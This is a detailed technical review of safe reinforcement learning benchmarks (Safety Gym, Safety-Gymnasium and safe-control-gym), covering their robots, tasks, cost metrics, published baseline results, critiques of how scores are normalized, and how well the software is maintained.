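Every task puts one robot on a flat, cluttered floor. Point, the simplest robot, has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so it must coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo walks on four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee, for twelve in all. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random movements should keep it upright and carry it some distance. A learning algorithm therefore doesn't have to learn to stand before it can learn to walk.

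All controls take values between −1 and 1. Ray and colleagues set the scaling partly by hand and partly from MuJoCo's defaults, and warn that it may not be the best choice. The scaling matters for safety methods that replace a dangerous action with the nearest safe one before the robot acts, because it affects which action counts as nearest.

The robot has one of three jobs. In Goal it drives to a marked circle, in Button it presses the highlighted button out of several, and in Push it moves a box into a marked circle. Each time it succeeds, the environment picks a new target and the robot continues until time runs out. The benchmark tasks also give a small reward at every step for progress towards the target. In Push, the robot earns this reward both for approaching the box and for moving the box closer to the circle.

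Five kinds of object can make a task unsafe:

| Object | What it is | What incurs a cost | Where it does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flat circle on the floor | Entering it | All constrained tasks |
| Vase | Small, light block | Touching or moving it | Goal, level 2 |
| Pillar | Rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it | Push, level 2 |
| Button | One of the buttons in the Button task | Pressing the wrong one | Button, levels 1 and 2 |
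| Gremlin | Block that moves in a small circle | Touching it | Button, levels 1 and 2 |

A hazard doesn't obstruct the robot, so driving across it is often the quickest route. A pillar would stop the robot even without a penalty. Avoiding gremlins requires timing. The robot must also avoid pressing a wrong button, even though it will be rewarded for pressing that same button a few moments later.

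Each combination of robot and job comes in three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, so researchers can use it to check whether an algorithm learns the job at all. Level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 is dense with them. With three robots and three jobs, that gives 9 unconstrained tasks and 18 constrained ones. In Goal and Push, levels 1 and 2 also differ in which objects count as unsafe. Level 1 contains a single vase or pillar that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, but hitting the same kind of object at level 2 does incur one.

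The environment draws a new layout at the start of every episode. The code (*engine.py* on GitHub) places objects one at a time at random, tries again when two would be too close, and discards the layout if it can't fit an object after 100 attempts. Ray and colleagues wanted to prevent agents from memorizing one safe route, which they considered a weakness of older benchmarks such as the Atari games. The standard tasks are a milder test of generalization than they could be, because they draw training and test layouts from the same distribution, though a researcher could use the environment builder to keep the two separate.

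### One episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 is level 1 of the Goal task for the Point robot. It has eight hazards and one vase, according to the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, which inherited the task. The environment scatters the hazards, vase, goal and robot over the floor, and the code stops with an error if the robot's starting position already incurs a cost.

At each step the agent receives 60 numbers. Twelve come from the robot's own motion sensors, three from each of the following: an accelerometer, a velocimeter, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, as the sample output in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* shows. The other 48 are simulated lidar readings, which Safety Gym by default calculates from the known positions of the objects, whereas real lidar measures distances with laser beams. The goal, the hazards and the vase each have their own ring of 16 readings, one for every 22.5 degrees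 around the robot. A reading is 0 if no object of that kind is within a distance of 3 in that direction, and it rises towards 1 as the nearest one gets closer. Each reading also spills over slightly into its neighbours, so that the readings don't jump when an object crosses from one direction into the next.

The agent gets a lot of information. Each kind of object has its own ring, so one object never hides another of a different kind, and the agent doesn't have to work out whether the thing ahead is a goal or a hazard. But the 60 numbers don't include the time left or the cost so far, so the agent can't tell whether it has used up its allowance of unsafe steps.

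Write $D_t$ for the robot's distance from the centre of the goal after step $t$, and let $g_t$ be 1 if the robot reaches the goal at that step and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + g_t .$$

If the goal is 1.5 away and its circle has the builder's default radius of 0.3, a robot that reaches the edge of the circle earns 1.2 for getting closer and 1 for arriving, or 2.2 in total. The distance reward depends only on the net change in distance, so a robot that goes around a hazard earns the same 2.2 as one that drives straight across, but takes longer. When the goal moves, the environment measures the distance afresh, so the robot loses no reward because the new goal is farther away. Caution therefore reduces an episode's reward mainly by leaving time for fewer goals.

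Each step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1, so a robot that crosses a hazard quickly incurs less cost than one that crosses it slowly. If a crossing takes 10 steps, a cost limit of 25 allows two crossings per episode. The agent can also sense the vase, but touching it adds no cost at this level.

Each episode runs for 1,000 steps, even if the agent enters a hazard. At the last step, the environment sent the same signal as for a finished task, and an algorithm that treated this as a true ending would learn that no reward or cost could have followed. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), an adapter for another code library, ends every episode one step early to avoid this error.

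### How to score an agent

Ray and colleagues recommend recording three quantities throughout training: the average reward per episode $J_r$, the average cost per episode $J_c$, and the cost rate $\rho_c$, which is the average cost per step since training began. With 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 25 on the cost per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025, so a run that ends with a higher rate exceeded the limit on average over training.

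"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the choice of cost rate is debatable. One alternative is to add up only the cost above the limit, but the paper argues that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whether above or below the limit. Dividing by the number of steps also makes runs of somewhat different lengths comparable, but it can mislead when the lengths differ greatly. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 100 per episode for its first million steps and 10 per episode from then on. Its cost rate is 0.055 after 2 million steps, more than twice the permitted level. After 10 million steps it is 0.019, which is within the limit, although the agent did the same harm in its first million steps.

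Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that stays within it, which is consistent with the constrained problem itself. Between two agents that stay within the limit and have had the same amount of training, one is better if it does at least as well on both reward and cost rate, and strictly better on one of them. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, because one agent may have a higher reward but also have incurred more cost during training.

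Taken literally, the rule would rank a PointGoal1 robot that never left its safe starting point, and so earned about zero reward, above an agent that reached twenty goals at a cost of 26. The rule is therefore informative only alongside the reward figures.

Safety Gym's users choose the form of the constraint and its limit. The environments return only a cost for each step, including a separate cost for each kind of object. Ray and colleagues list $d = 25$ among the settings of their own experiments, alongside the size of the neural networks. A limit of 10 would be equally valid, but the resulting scores would not be directly comparable with theirs.

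Algorithms whose critics predict discounted costs also have to convert the limit. Zifan Wu and colleagues do this in the code for an off-policy algorithm, available in uithub's *CAL* (2024). They spread the limit evenly over the episode and then discount it:

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} .$$

With $d = 25$, $T = 1{,}000$ steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the converted limit is 2.5.

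Rewards and costs differ in size from task to task, so Ray and colleagues divide them by the final results of ordinary PPO on the same task before averaging:

$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\mathrm{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\mathrm{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}} .$$

The middle quantity, the violation, compares an algorithm's excess cost with PPO's. If the limit is 25 and PPO has a cost of 75 on some task, PPO is 50 over. An algorithm with a cost of 30 is 5 over, a tenth of PPO's excess, so its violation is 0.1. An algorithm with a cost of 20 is under the limit and has a violation of 0. The normalized cost in many later papers is instead the cost divided by the limit, which would be 1.2 and 0.8 for the same two algorithms.

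The violation metric is only useful on tasks where PPO clearly exceeds the limit. On tasks where PPO meets the limit, the denominator would be zero or negative, so the full definition replaces it with one millionth. An excess of 1 would then count as a violation of one million.

### The results of 2019

Ray and colleagues trained PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on all 18 constrained tasks with three seeds. Each run lasted 10 million steps with Point or Car and 100 million with Doggo, for a total of 2.16 billion steps per algorithm, five-sixths of them with Doggo. For researchers with less computing power, they proposed a set of six tasks (PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1) that takes 150 million steps per seed instead of 720 million.

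Each cell below gives the normalized reward followed by the violation.

| Algorithm | All 18 tasks | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 / 1.132 | 1.436 / 0.975 | 1.158 / 0.909 | 0.688 / 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 / 0.026 | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
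| CPO | 0.784 / 0.593 | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

CPO earned more than twice the reward of either Lagrangian method but ranks below both because it far exceeded the limit. With Doggo, its violation was higher than that of PPO, which has no safety constraint. TRPO is a slightly fairer comparison, since CPO is a modified TRPO. TRPO's violation with Doggo was 1.513, and CPO's constraint reduced that by about 30%.

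The Lagrangian methods were not perfectly safe either. Ray and colleagues describe them as keeping to the limit "more-or-less reliably". Their average violation of 0.026 over 54 runs could mean that many runs were slightly over the limit, or that 53 were within it and one was over by 1.4 times PPO's excess.

Neither Lagrangian method beats the other under the ranking rule, even if both count as safe. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward over the 18 tasks, but PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate, at 0.245 of PPO's compared with 0.265. CPO's cost rate was 0.646 of PPO's.

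With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian got no reward and TRPO-Lagrangian got about a twentieth of PPO's. Yet the same robot learned to walk to its targets with PPO, and the Lagrangian methods made progress with Point and Car. Walking and avoiding hazards could therefore each be learned, but no algorithm in the study managed both together. The penalty on cost may grow before the robot has learned to walk, making it safest to stand around. The experiments don't test this explanation, and Ray and colleagues leave the problem to future algorithms.

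Denser hazards also cut the reward sharply. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's normalized reward fell from 0.354 to 0.126 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.509 to 0.153. It's hard to know how much of that drop is due to weaknesses in the algorithms. PPO drives through hazards at both levels, so its reward is a poor estimate of what a safe agent could achieve, and nobody had calculated the highest reward possible within the limit. PPO's reward isn't an upper bound even for unsafe agents, since TRPO scored 1.436 with Point. CPO's violation fell from 0.757 to 0.428, but that doesn't mean it was safer at level 2, because violation is measured as a fraction of PPO's excess, and PPO's cost was much higher there.

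Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and they caution that the results don't show the best any of them could do. Because of this, and because they used only three seeds per task, the small differences in the table deserve little weight. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is large enough to be real for these implementations and settings, but the 2019 experiments don't show whether better tuning would have closed it.

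They also proposed two experiments on transfer. The first would move an agent trained at level 1 to level 2 of the same task and measure how quickly it adapted to the stricter safety requirements. The second would keep the hazards the same but change the task, to test whether the agent forgot how to be safe while learning the new one. The standard environments are enough for the first experiment, but the second needs new ones made with the environment builder.

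### What became of the software

Safety Gym is no longer maintained. Its code repository is marked "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)", according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page. The last recorded change dates from April 2023, and OpenAI had tested the code on macOS Mojave (2018) and Ubuntu 16.04 (2016). OpenAI also archived the companion code for the five algorithms, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai*.

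The bigger obstacle to running Safety Gym today is its dependence on mujoco-py, a library that lets Python programs use the MuJoCo simulator. OpenAI's robotics team maintained the library, but it is now deprecated, and its GitHub page directs new users to MuJoCo's official Python interface. It doesn't work with any MuJoCo version after 2.1.0, which was released in October 2021. By May 2026 its repository had also been archived, with no changes since December 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms.

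Safety Gym has a similar problem with OpenAI Gym, the standard interface through which learning algorithms exchange actions and observations with an environment. Gym's maintainers moved their work to a replacement, Gymnasium, and according to the notice in GitHub's *Gym*, the original will receive no further updates. Several unresolved reports in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-gym issues and pull requests* come from users who couldn't install Safety Gym or load its robots. One contributor proposed updating it to work with newer versions of Gym and mujoco-py.

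Some researchers kept using the suite in modified copies. In 2024, Wu and colleagues included a copy with the CAL code that still ran on mujoco-py, with another group's changes to speed up training. They ran all their baselines on this copy, so the comparison within their paper is fair, but their scores may not be comparable with those from 2019, even though the tasks have the same names.

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the Safety Gym environments on a current version of MuJoCo without mujoco-py, fixed bugs they had found in the original, and released the result as Safety-Gymnasium.

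## Safety-Gymnasium (2023)

Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's Goal, Push and Button tasks, its three original robots and its three levels of difficulty. Ji and colleagues replaced the underlying software and added new robots, speed limits, camera input and tasks for several agents.

### Changes to the software and the robots

The suite uses MuJoCo's own Python interface, so a single command installs it, and Ji and colleagues report that it renders images on a CPU twice as fast as Safety Gym did. A Gymnasium environment returns five values after each action: the next observation, the reward, a signal that the task has ended, a signal that time has run out, and a dictionary of extra information. Safety-Gymnasium adds the cost directly after the reward but otherwise follows Gymnasium's conventions.

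It's hard to overlook the cost when writing an algorithm for this interface, but tools written for ordinary Gymnasium are designed for five values rather than six. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, an early release fixed the component that restarts finished episodes, because the standard version left out the cost. Later releases added converters. According to the project's README by Ji and colleagues, every task now also has a standard five-value version, which puts the cost in the extra-information dictionary. The two separate ending signals also fix a problem in Safety Gym, where running out of time at step 1,000 looked the same as finishing the task.

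Safety-Gymnasium adds two robots, Racecar and Ant, to Point, Car and Doggo. Racecar copies the dynamics of a small research car built at MIT. Its controls set the speed of the rear wheels and the angle of the front wheels, up to 45 degrees either way, so unlike Point it can't turn on the spot. Ant has four legs and eight motors, compared with Doggo's twelve. Ji and colleagues also changed the physical parameters of Point and Car, which had oscillated too much in the original. The robot in the new PointGoal1 is therefore slightly different from the one in the 2019 task of the same name, so scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

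Ji and colleagues list several faults in Safety Gym. One of its two kinds of simulated lidar, not the default, couldn't detect low objects. They also object to reducing every cost to 0 or 1, because a robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that hits it hard. Yet the cost rules they wrote for their own additions (speed limits, the Circle task and the robot hands) also all return 0 or 1.

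### The five families of tasks

| Family | What the agents do | Tasks with published results in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Goal, Push, Button and Circle, with any of five robots | 40 |
| Velocity | Six robots run, hop or swim under a speed limit | 6 |
| Multi-agent | Several agents control parts of one robot, or separate robots drive to goals | 8, all with speed limits |
| Camera | Robots work on building sites or drive on race tracks | None |
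| Isaac Gym | Robot hands throw and catch a ball, or a mobile arm handles objects | None |

Circle is the main addition to navigation. The robot earns reward for running around a circle of radius $d$, and walls mark off part of the floor. With $(x, y)$ for its position and $v$ for its velocity, the reward and cost at each step are

$$r = \frac{v^{\top}[-y,\, x]}{1 + \big|\,\lVert (x,y) \rVert - d\,\big|}, \qquad c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |x| > x_{\lim}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

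The numerator is large when the robot moves quickly around the centre, and the denominator grows as it strays from the circle. If the radius is 1.5, a robot that follows the circle at a speed of 1 earns 1.5 per step. At the same speed but only 1.0 from the centre, it earns $1.0 / 1.5 \approx 0.67$. Part of the circle lies beyond the walls, so a safe robot has to cut its laps short and earns less reward. Ji and colleagues also describe a task called Run, in which the robot starts in a random direction at a set speed and has to reach the far side of the map. They give no results for it, and the README's list of environments omits it.

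The camera tasks replace the sensor readings with colour images, with or without the distance to each point. On the building site, the robot parks, operates machines or moves boxes, and the harder levels add restricted areas, fuel drums and exhaust fans. In FormulaOne, the robot starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and has to avoid the barriers. Ji and colleagues wrote in the README that they were still validating these tasks with baseline algorithms.

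The robot hands run on Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that uses graphics processors to run many copies of a task in parallel. The other families run on MuJoCo with ordinary processors, as Safety Gym did, and train far more slowly than CRAX. A ball drops near one hand, which has to throw it to the other. In the simpler version, the agent receives 398 numbers at each step and sets 40 motor commands. The constraint applies to the robot's own body. The forefinger can swing 20 degrees to either side, but each step in which it swings more than 10 degrees incurs a cost of 1. A stricter version also limits how far two other joints of that finger may bend. Such a rule could protect a fragile joint on a real hand.

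### Random layouts and fixed speed limits

Navigation and velocity supply all the single-agent results, and they test different abilities. In Goal, Push and Button, every episode has a new layout. The agent has to detect the hazards with its sensors and work out a route it has never taken, and some layouts are harder than others, so even a fixed policy has a cost that varies from one episode to the next. (Circle is an exception, since its walls don't move.)

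A velocity task has no obstacles. The agent controls one of six standard MuJoCo robots, the reward is mostly for moving forward quickly, and the cost depends on the robot's own speed:

$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v > v_{\text{limit}}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad v = \sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} .$$

For robots that move only along a line, $v$ is simply $|v_x|$. Swimmer, a jointed chain, also counts only its forward speed, because it moves by swinging from side to side. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the documentation page for these tasks, gives the limits:

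| Robot | Speed limit, current version (v1) | Speed limit, first version (v0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.7402 | 0.37315 |
| Swimmer | 0.2282 | 0.04845 |
| Humanoid | 1.4149 | 2.3475 |
| Walker2d | 2.3415 | 1.7075 |
| Ant | 2.6222 | 2.5745 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.2096 | 2.8795 |

Each velocity limit is half the top speed that PPO reached after training without any constraint. One edition of the *Safe Velocity* documentation gives the length of that training as one million steps, and another gives ten million. The discrepancy matters to anyone setting a limit for a new robot by the same rule, because PPO may run faster after longer training, which would raise the limit. Swimmer's limit is almost five times as high in the current version of the tasks as in the first, and Humanoid's is 40% lower, so a paper that reports a velocity score needs to name the version.

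In a velocity task, the agent's best strategy is to run just below a fixed speed, which it can learn once and repeat in every episode. Reward and cost also depend on almost the same quantity, so the agent can reduce its cost only by slowing down, whereas a robot in a navigation task can often steer around a hazard and lose only a little time.

### The results of 2023

Ji and colleagues tested PPO and eight constrained algorithms from SafePO, with a cost limit of 25 throughout. Each score is the average of ten evaluations per seed. They report using three seeds for a comparison on ten of the tasks, but for the full table they say only "multiple random seeds" and give no measure of spread. Some of the published averages suggest that the number of seeds varied. For example, PID-Lagrangian recorded an average cost of 17.45 with Ant on Button. If each evaluation is one episode and its cost is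 a whole number, three seeds can't produce that average, but two can ($349/20$).

In the scores below, reward is normalized by PPO's reward and cost by the cost limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less reward. Both figures follow largely from how the tasks are set up. PPO's cost averages almost 30 times the limit, so an algorithm that only just met the limit on every task would have about 97% less cost. A robot that has to stay below half of PPO's top speed will lose a large part of any reward for speed. HalfCheetah and Walker2d kept 44% of PPO's reward. Humanoid kept 72%, partly because it also earns reward at every step for staying upright.

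Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on these tasks. That is true only if the average is taken over all six robots. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.98 times the limit, but it was 0.15 times the limit with Ant and 2.38 times with Humanoid. Each task is a separate constrained problem, so a low cost with one robot doesn't make up for exceeding the limit with another. With Humanoid, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's reward, the same as PPO-Lagrangian, which kept its cost to 0.76 times the limit.

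Navigation was much harder. The level 1 results cover eight constrained algorithms with five robots, or 40 combinations for each task. The next table shows how many stayed within the limit, and how many of those earned at least a tenth of PPO's reward. The velocity results cover 48 combinations, from eight algorithms and six robots.

| Task | Combinations | Within the limit | Within the limit and at least a tenth of PPO's reward |
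|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, level 1 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Button, level 1 | 40 | 13 | 1 |
| Goal, level 1 | 40 | 25 | 19 |
| Push, level 1 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Velocity | 48 | 44 | 44 |

Fewer than half of the 160 combinations of algorithm and navigation task met the limit. PPO-Lagrangian met it most often, on 14 of its 20 tasks, while RCPO and FOCOPS each met it on 7. On Circle, most algorithms learned the task but went outside the walls too often. On Button, hardly any algorithm stayed within the limit and still earned much reward. The best policy within the limit was PID-Lagrangian with Ant, which earned about a tenth of PPO's reward, and with Racecar every algorithm broke the limit. Robots on Button must avoid moving blocks, hazards and the wrong buttons at once, and these results don't show which caused the most trouble.

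Doggo did as poorly on Goal as it had in 2019. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 2.00 there at zero cost, compared with 43.10 for PPO. At level 2, the best constrained algorithm earned 0.28 and PPO 42.04. But on Circle, PPO-Lagrangian earned 77% of PPO's reward with Doggo at less than half the cost limit, so it can teach the robot to move under a constraint. Doggo may do better on Circle because the danger is at the edges, which leaves it room to practise walking before it incurs much cost, whereas the hazards on Goal are scattered all over the floor.

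Ji and colleagues conclude that second-order algorithms, which use curvature to choose each step as TRPO does, earned less reward on the velocity tasks but were better suited to navigation. The final level 1 scores don't clearly support the claim about navigation. The four second-order methods (CPO, PCPO, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian) met the cost limit in 32 of 80 combinations, and the other four methods did so in 41. If policies must also earn at least a tenth of PPO's reward, the counts are 25 and 24. The conclusion may still be right about how smoothly cost behaved during training, which final scores don't measure.

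### PPO as a yardstick

Normalized reward is measured relative to PPO's reward, which isn't the maximum possible, so a constrained algorithm can score above 1. With Car on Circle, five of the eight constrained algorithms earned more than PPO, including TRPO-Lagrangian at 1.69 times PPO's reward. All five broke the cost limit, but with Point on level 2 of Circle, CPO, PCPO, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit and still earned between 79 and 85, compared with 54 for PPO.

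So PPO had not learned those tasks very well. Part of the other algorithms' lead may come from their parent algorithms, since all four descend from TRPO or the natural policy gradient. SafePO contains both parents, but Ji and colleagues don't report their scores alongside the others. The choice of parent can't explain the whole lead, because PID-Lagrangian is built on PPO and also earned 84 on that task, though at a cost well over the limit. Dividing each method's reward by that of its unconstrained parent would help to separate the reward lost to the safety constraint from the quality of the learning algorithm.

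The largest ratio in the table is RCPO's 5.30 with Point on Push, at a cost just under the limit. RCPO earned a reward of 4.35 per episode and PPO earned 0.82. Across all five robots, PPO's level 1 reward was between 0.46 and 1.13 on Push and between 11 and 82 on Goal, so it had barely learned to push the box. Dividing by such a small reward turns modest differences into large ratios, which can dominate an average. RCPO's mean ratio over the 20 level 1 navigation tasks is 0.78 with this result and 0.55 without it.

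The same weakness makes Push look easier in the table of combinations than it is. With Ant on Push, all eight constrained algorithms had a cost of nearly zero, and most earned more than a tenth of PPO's reward. But the highest raw reward among them was 0.15, so the robots probably stayed safe by doing very little.

A low ratio is just as hard to interpret. When PPO-Lagrangian earns 1% of PPO's reward with Car on Button, the algorithm may be poor, or the limit may rule out most of what PPO did, since PPO's cost there was 16 times the limit. As with the 2019 results, there is no estimate of the best safe reward, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The raw rewards and costs for each task, listed in the paper's appendix, are more informative than the ratios.

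### Several agents in one body

All the published multi-agent results come from velocity tasks in which agents split control of one robot's joints. In 2x4Ant, for example, two agents control four joints each. The agents share one reward, but each has its own cost and its own limit. A robot can be divided in many ways, and according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Tasks*, the developers set speed limits for only eight typical divisions.

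Ji and colleagues compared two algorithms that ignore cost, MAPPO and HAPPO, with two constrained ones, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. HAPPO got higher rewards than MAPPO on all eight tasks, and both far exceeded the cost limit of 25 on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on seven tasks and MACPO on four. On six of those seven, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was below 1. It may have been more conservative than necessary, since MACPO got higher rewards on both HalfCheetah tasks and stayed within the limit on one of them.

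The normalized table in the main text covers only seven tasks. It omits Swimmer, the one task on which MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit, with a cost of 59.73. MACPO stayed within the limit on Swimmer but ended with a negative reward, which suggests that the robot hardly moved forward. The appendix gives the full scores, but a reader who saw only the main table would think that MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on every task.

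These tasks test cooperation only narrowly. The agents are joined together and all benefit from moving forward, so they never have to avoid colliding with one another. The tasks with separate robots, which the developers added later in 2023, come closer to testing collision avoidance.

### The suite in 2026

Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium has had no new release for three years. According to RepositoryStats' page *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*, the last GitHub release, version 1.2.0, came out on 22 August 2023. The newest installable version, 1.2.1, came out two days later, according to a database of software vulnerabilities.

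Changes to the code have been rare since then. In February 2025, RepositoryStats counted 70 commits (changes to the main code), the latest about nine months old. Ecosyste.ms recorded one more upload to the repository on 27 February 2025. Activity may have continued after that, since *safe policy optimization*, a copy of one of GitHub's topic lists, marks the repository as updated on 4 December 2025, but it doesn't show what changed. The research group, PKU-Alignment, now describes its focus as the alignment of large language models.

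The software's age is most obvious in its dependencies. An early version of the project file fixes MuJoCo at version 2.3.0 and Gymnasium at 0.26.3, and a later release raised Gymnasium to 0.28.1. The README lists Python 3.8 or newer as a requirement but excludes 3.11, because pygame, a graphics library that the suite needs, doesn't work with that version. Google DeepMind's *mujoco 4.0.1* (2026) requires at least Python 3.11. Going by these requirements, no version of Python supports both Safety-Gymnasium and the current simulator. Researchers can still run the suite in an isolated installation with the older versions. Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium largely because its predecessor depended on outdated software, and their suite is now developing the same problem.

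The robot-hand tasks are worse off because they depend on Isaac Gym, a simulator that NVIDIA has stopped supporting. NVIDIA now directs users to its successor, Isaac Lab. According to the README, users must also download the newest camera and Isaac Gym tasks by hand because the files were too large for PyPI, the usual source of Python packages.

Unresolved problem reports have accumulated slowly, from 4 in February 2025 to 10 in a later count. Most of the reports in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/safety-gymnasium issues and pull requests*, which runs to late 2024, are questions about installing the suite, drawing images or changing settings. In a more serious report, now closed, a user found that the option controlling random layouts could produce the same layout whatever the random seed. An agent trained that way could memorize a route.

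People still use the suite. The download counter Pepy records 93,769 downloads of the package in total and 2,746 in the most recent 30 days, although some come from automated software tests and one researcher may download it many times. PKU-Alignment's GitHub page has 571 stars (bookmarks), up from 427 in February 2025. In the last quarter that Pepy covers, 43% of downloads were of version 1.0.0 and 25% were of version 0.4.1, which predates the camera, multi-agent and Isaac Gym tasks. Neither 1.2.0 nor 1.2.1 was among the eight most downloaded versions. Much of the current use must therefore be of navigation and velocity, the two single-agent families with published baselines.

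## Other robot suites and recorded datasets (2021 to 2024)

In Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, a learning algorithm has no information about how its robot moves until it tries moving it. Control engineers instead write down a machine's equations of motion, and for a simple machine they can compute a good controller before it has moved. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) presented *safe-control-gym*, a suite on which both kinds of method can run.

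Three more suites followed within two years. Bullet-Safety-Gym offered tasks like Safety Gym's in a free simulator, GUARD added robots and moving hazards, and DSRL had agents learn from recorded data instead of by trial and error.

### safe-control-gym: tasks with known physics

The suite, from the University of Toronto, simulates a cart-pole (a cart on a track that has to balance a hinged pole) and two quadrotors (drones with four propellers). One quadrotor can only move up and down, while the other can move anywhere in a vertical plane. Each machine has to hold a position or follow a path, such as a circle or a figure of eight.

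For the up-and-down drone, with height $z$, mass $m$, thrust $T$ and gravity $g$, the equation of motion is

$$\ddot{z} = \frac{T}{m} - g .$$

A controller that knows this equation can work out at once that the drone hovers at $T = mg$, whereas PPO has to find the right thrust by trying others. The planar drone also has a sideways position $x$ and a tilt $\theta$, and its two pairs of motors produce thrusts $T_1$ and $T_2$:

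$$\ddot{x} = \frac{(T_1 + T_2)\sin\theta}{m}, \qquad \ddot{z} = \frac{(T_1 + T_2)\cos\theta}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot{\theta} = \frac{(T_2 - T_1)\,b}{I} .$$

Here $b$ is the motors' leverage and $I$ is the drone's resistance to turning. The drone can accelerate sideways only by tilting, and tilting reduces its lift.

safe-control-gym supplies these equations in symbolic form, so a program can differentiate them and plan with them. It supplies the safety constraints in the same form. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the machine's state at step $i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ the command it receives, a constraint is a function $c$ with

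$$c(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{u}_i) \le 0 \quad \text{at every step } i .$$

Keeping a cart within 1 metre of the centre takes two constraints, $x - 1 \le 0$ and $-x - 1 \le 0$. A single step outside is a violation, whereas Safety Gym allows 25 unsafe steps. Constraints can also apply to the commands, for example to cap a motor's thrust. Control papers use "cost" differently, to mean a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort that the controller minimizes. The suite gives a learning agent the negative of that sum as its reward.

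Researchers can also make the equations wrong on purpose by randomizing the masses and lengths, adding noise to the commands or sensor readings, or pushing the machine with an outside force such as wind. The disturbances are repeatable, so researchers can test every method under the same ones.

Yuan and colleagues used the suite to compare PPO and SAC with GP-MPC, a controller that combines model predictive control (MPC) with a Gaussian process (GP). MPC uses the equations to predict where a sequence of commands would take the machine over a short period, chooses the best sequence that satisfies the constraints, carries out only the first command, and then plans again. The GP is a statistical model that learns to predict the difference between the motion given by the equations and the actual motion, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The controller keeps the machine farther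 from the constraints where the uncertainty is larger.

GP-MPC started from a model whose physical parameters were 150% too high and used a Gaussian process to learn corrections. Suppose the up-and-down drone's mass is 1.5 times its true value in the model. To hover, the controller applies a thrust of $1.5\,mg$, and the drone accelerates upwards at $0.5\,g$, or about 4.9 m/s². The model predicted no acceleration, so the Gaussian process learns a correction of 4.9 m/s².

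Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. It reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. With enough data, PPO and SAC came close to it at balancing the pole, and PPO matched it at flying the planar drone along a path. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of GP-MPC's advantage to its prior model, even though that model was inaccurate. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing the physics more than the quality of either learning method.

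The safety results were similar. For the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues recorded the fraction of time each method violated a constraint. One method was PPO with a safety layer, which filters the policy's actions before they reach the robot. Before the policy trains, a neural network learns a linear estimate of how the next constraint value depends on the action. The layer then replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. For example, if the constraint value is 0.2, each unit of throttle adds 0.5, and the limit is 0.4, then when the policy outputs a throttle of 0.8, the layer predicts $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ and cuts the throttle to 0.4.

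GP-MPC and a filter based on the known equations both needed much less data than PPO with the safety layer to reduce their violations. After training, all three were about equally safe. Plain PPO also violated the constraints less as it learned, but it never did as well as GP-MPC. In a second test, the permitted area was narrower than the path the drone had to follow. GP-MPC stayed inside the area by following the path less closely, while PPO with the safety layer struggled to do both.

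The 2021 suite included neither CPO nor any Lagrangian method, so the comparison is of little use for judging the baselines in Safety Gym. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a later work from the University of Toronto, uses safe-control-gym to test model-free learning for constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer.

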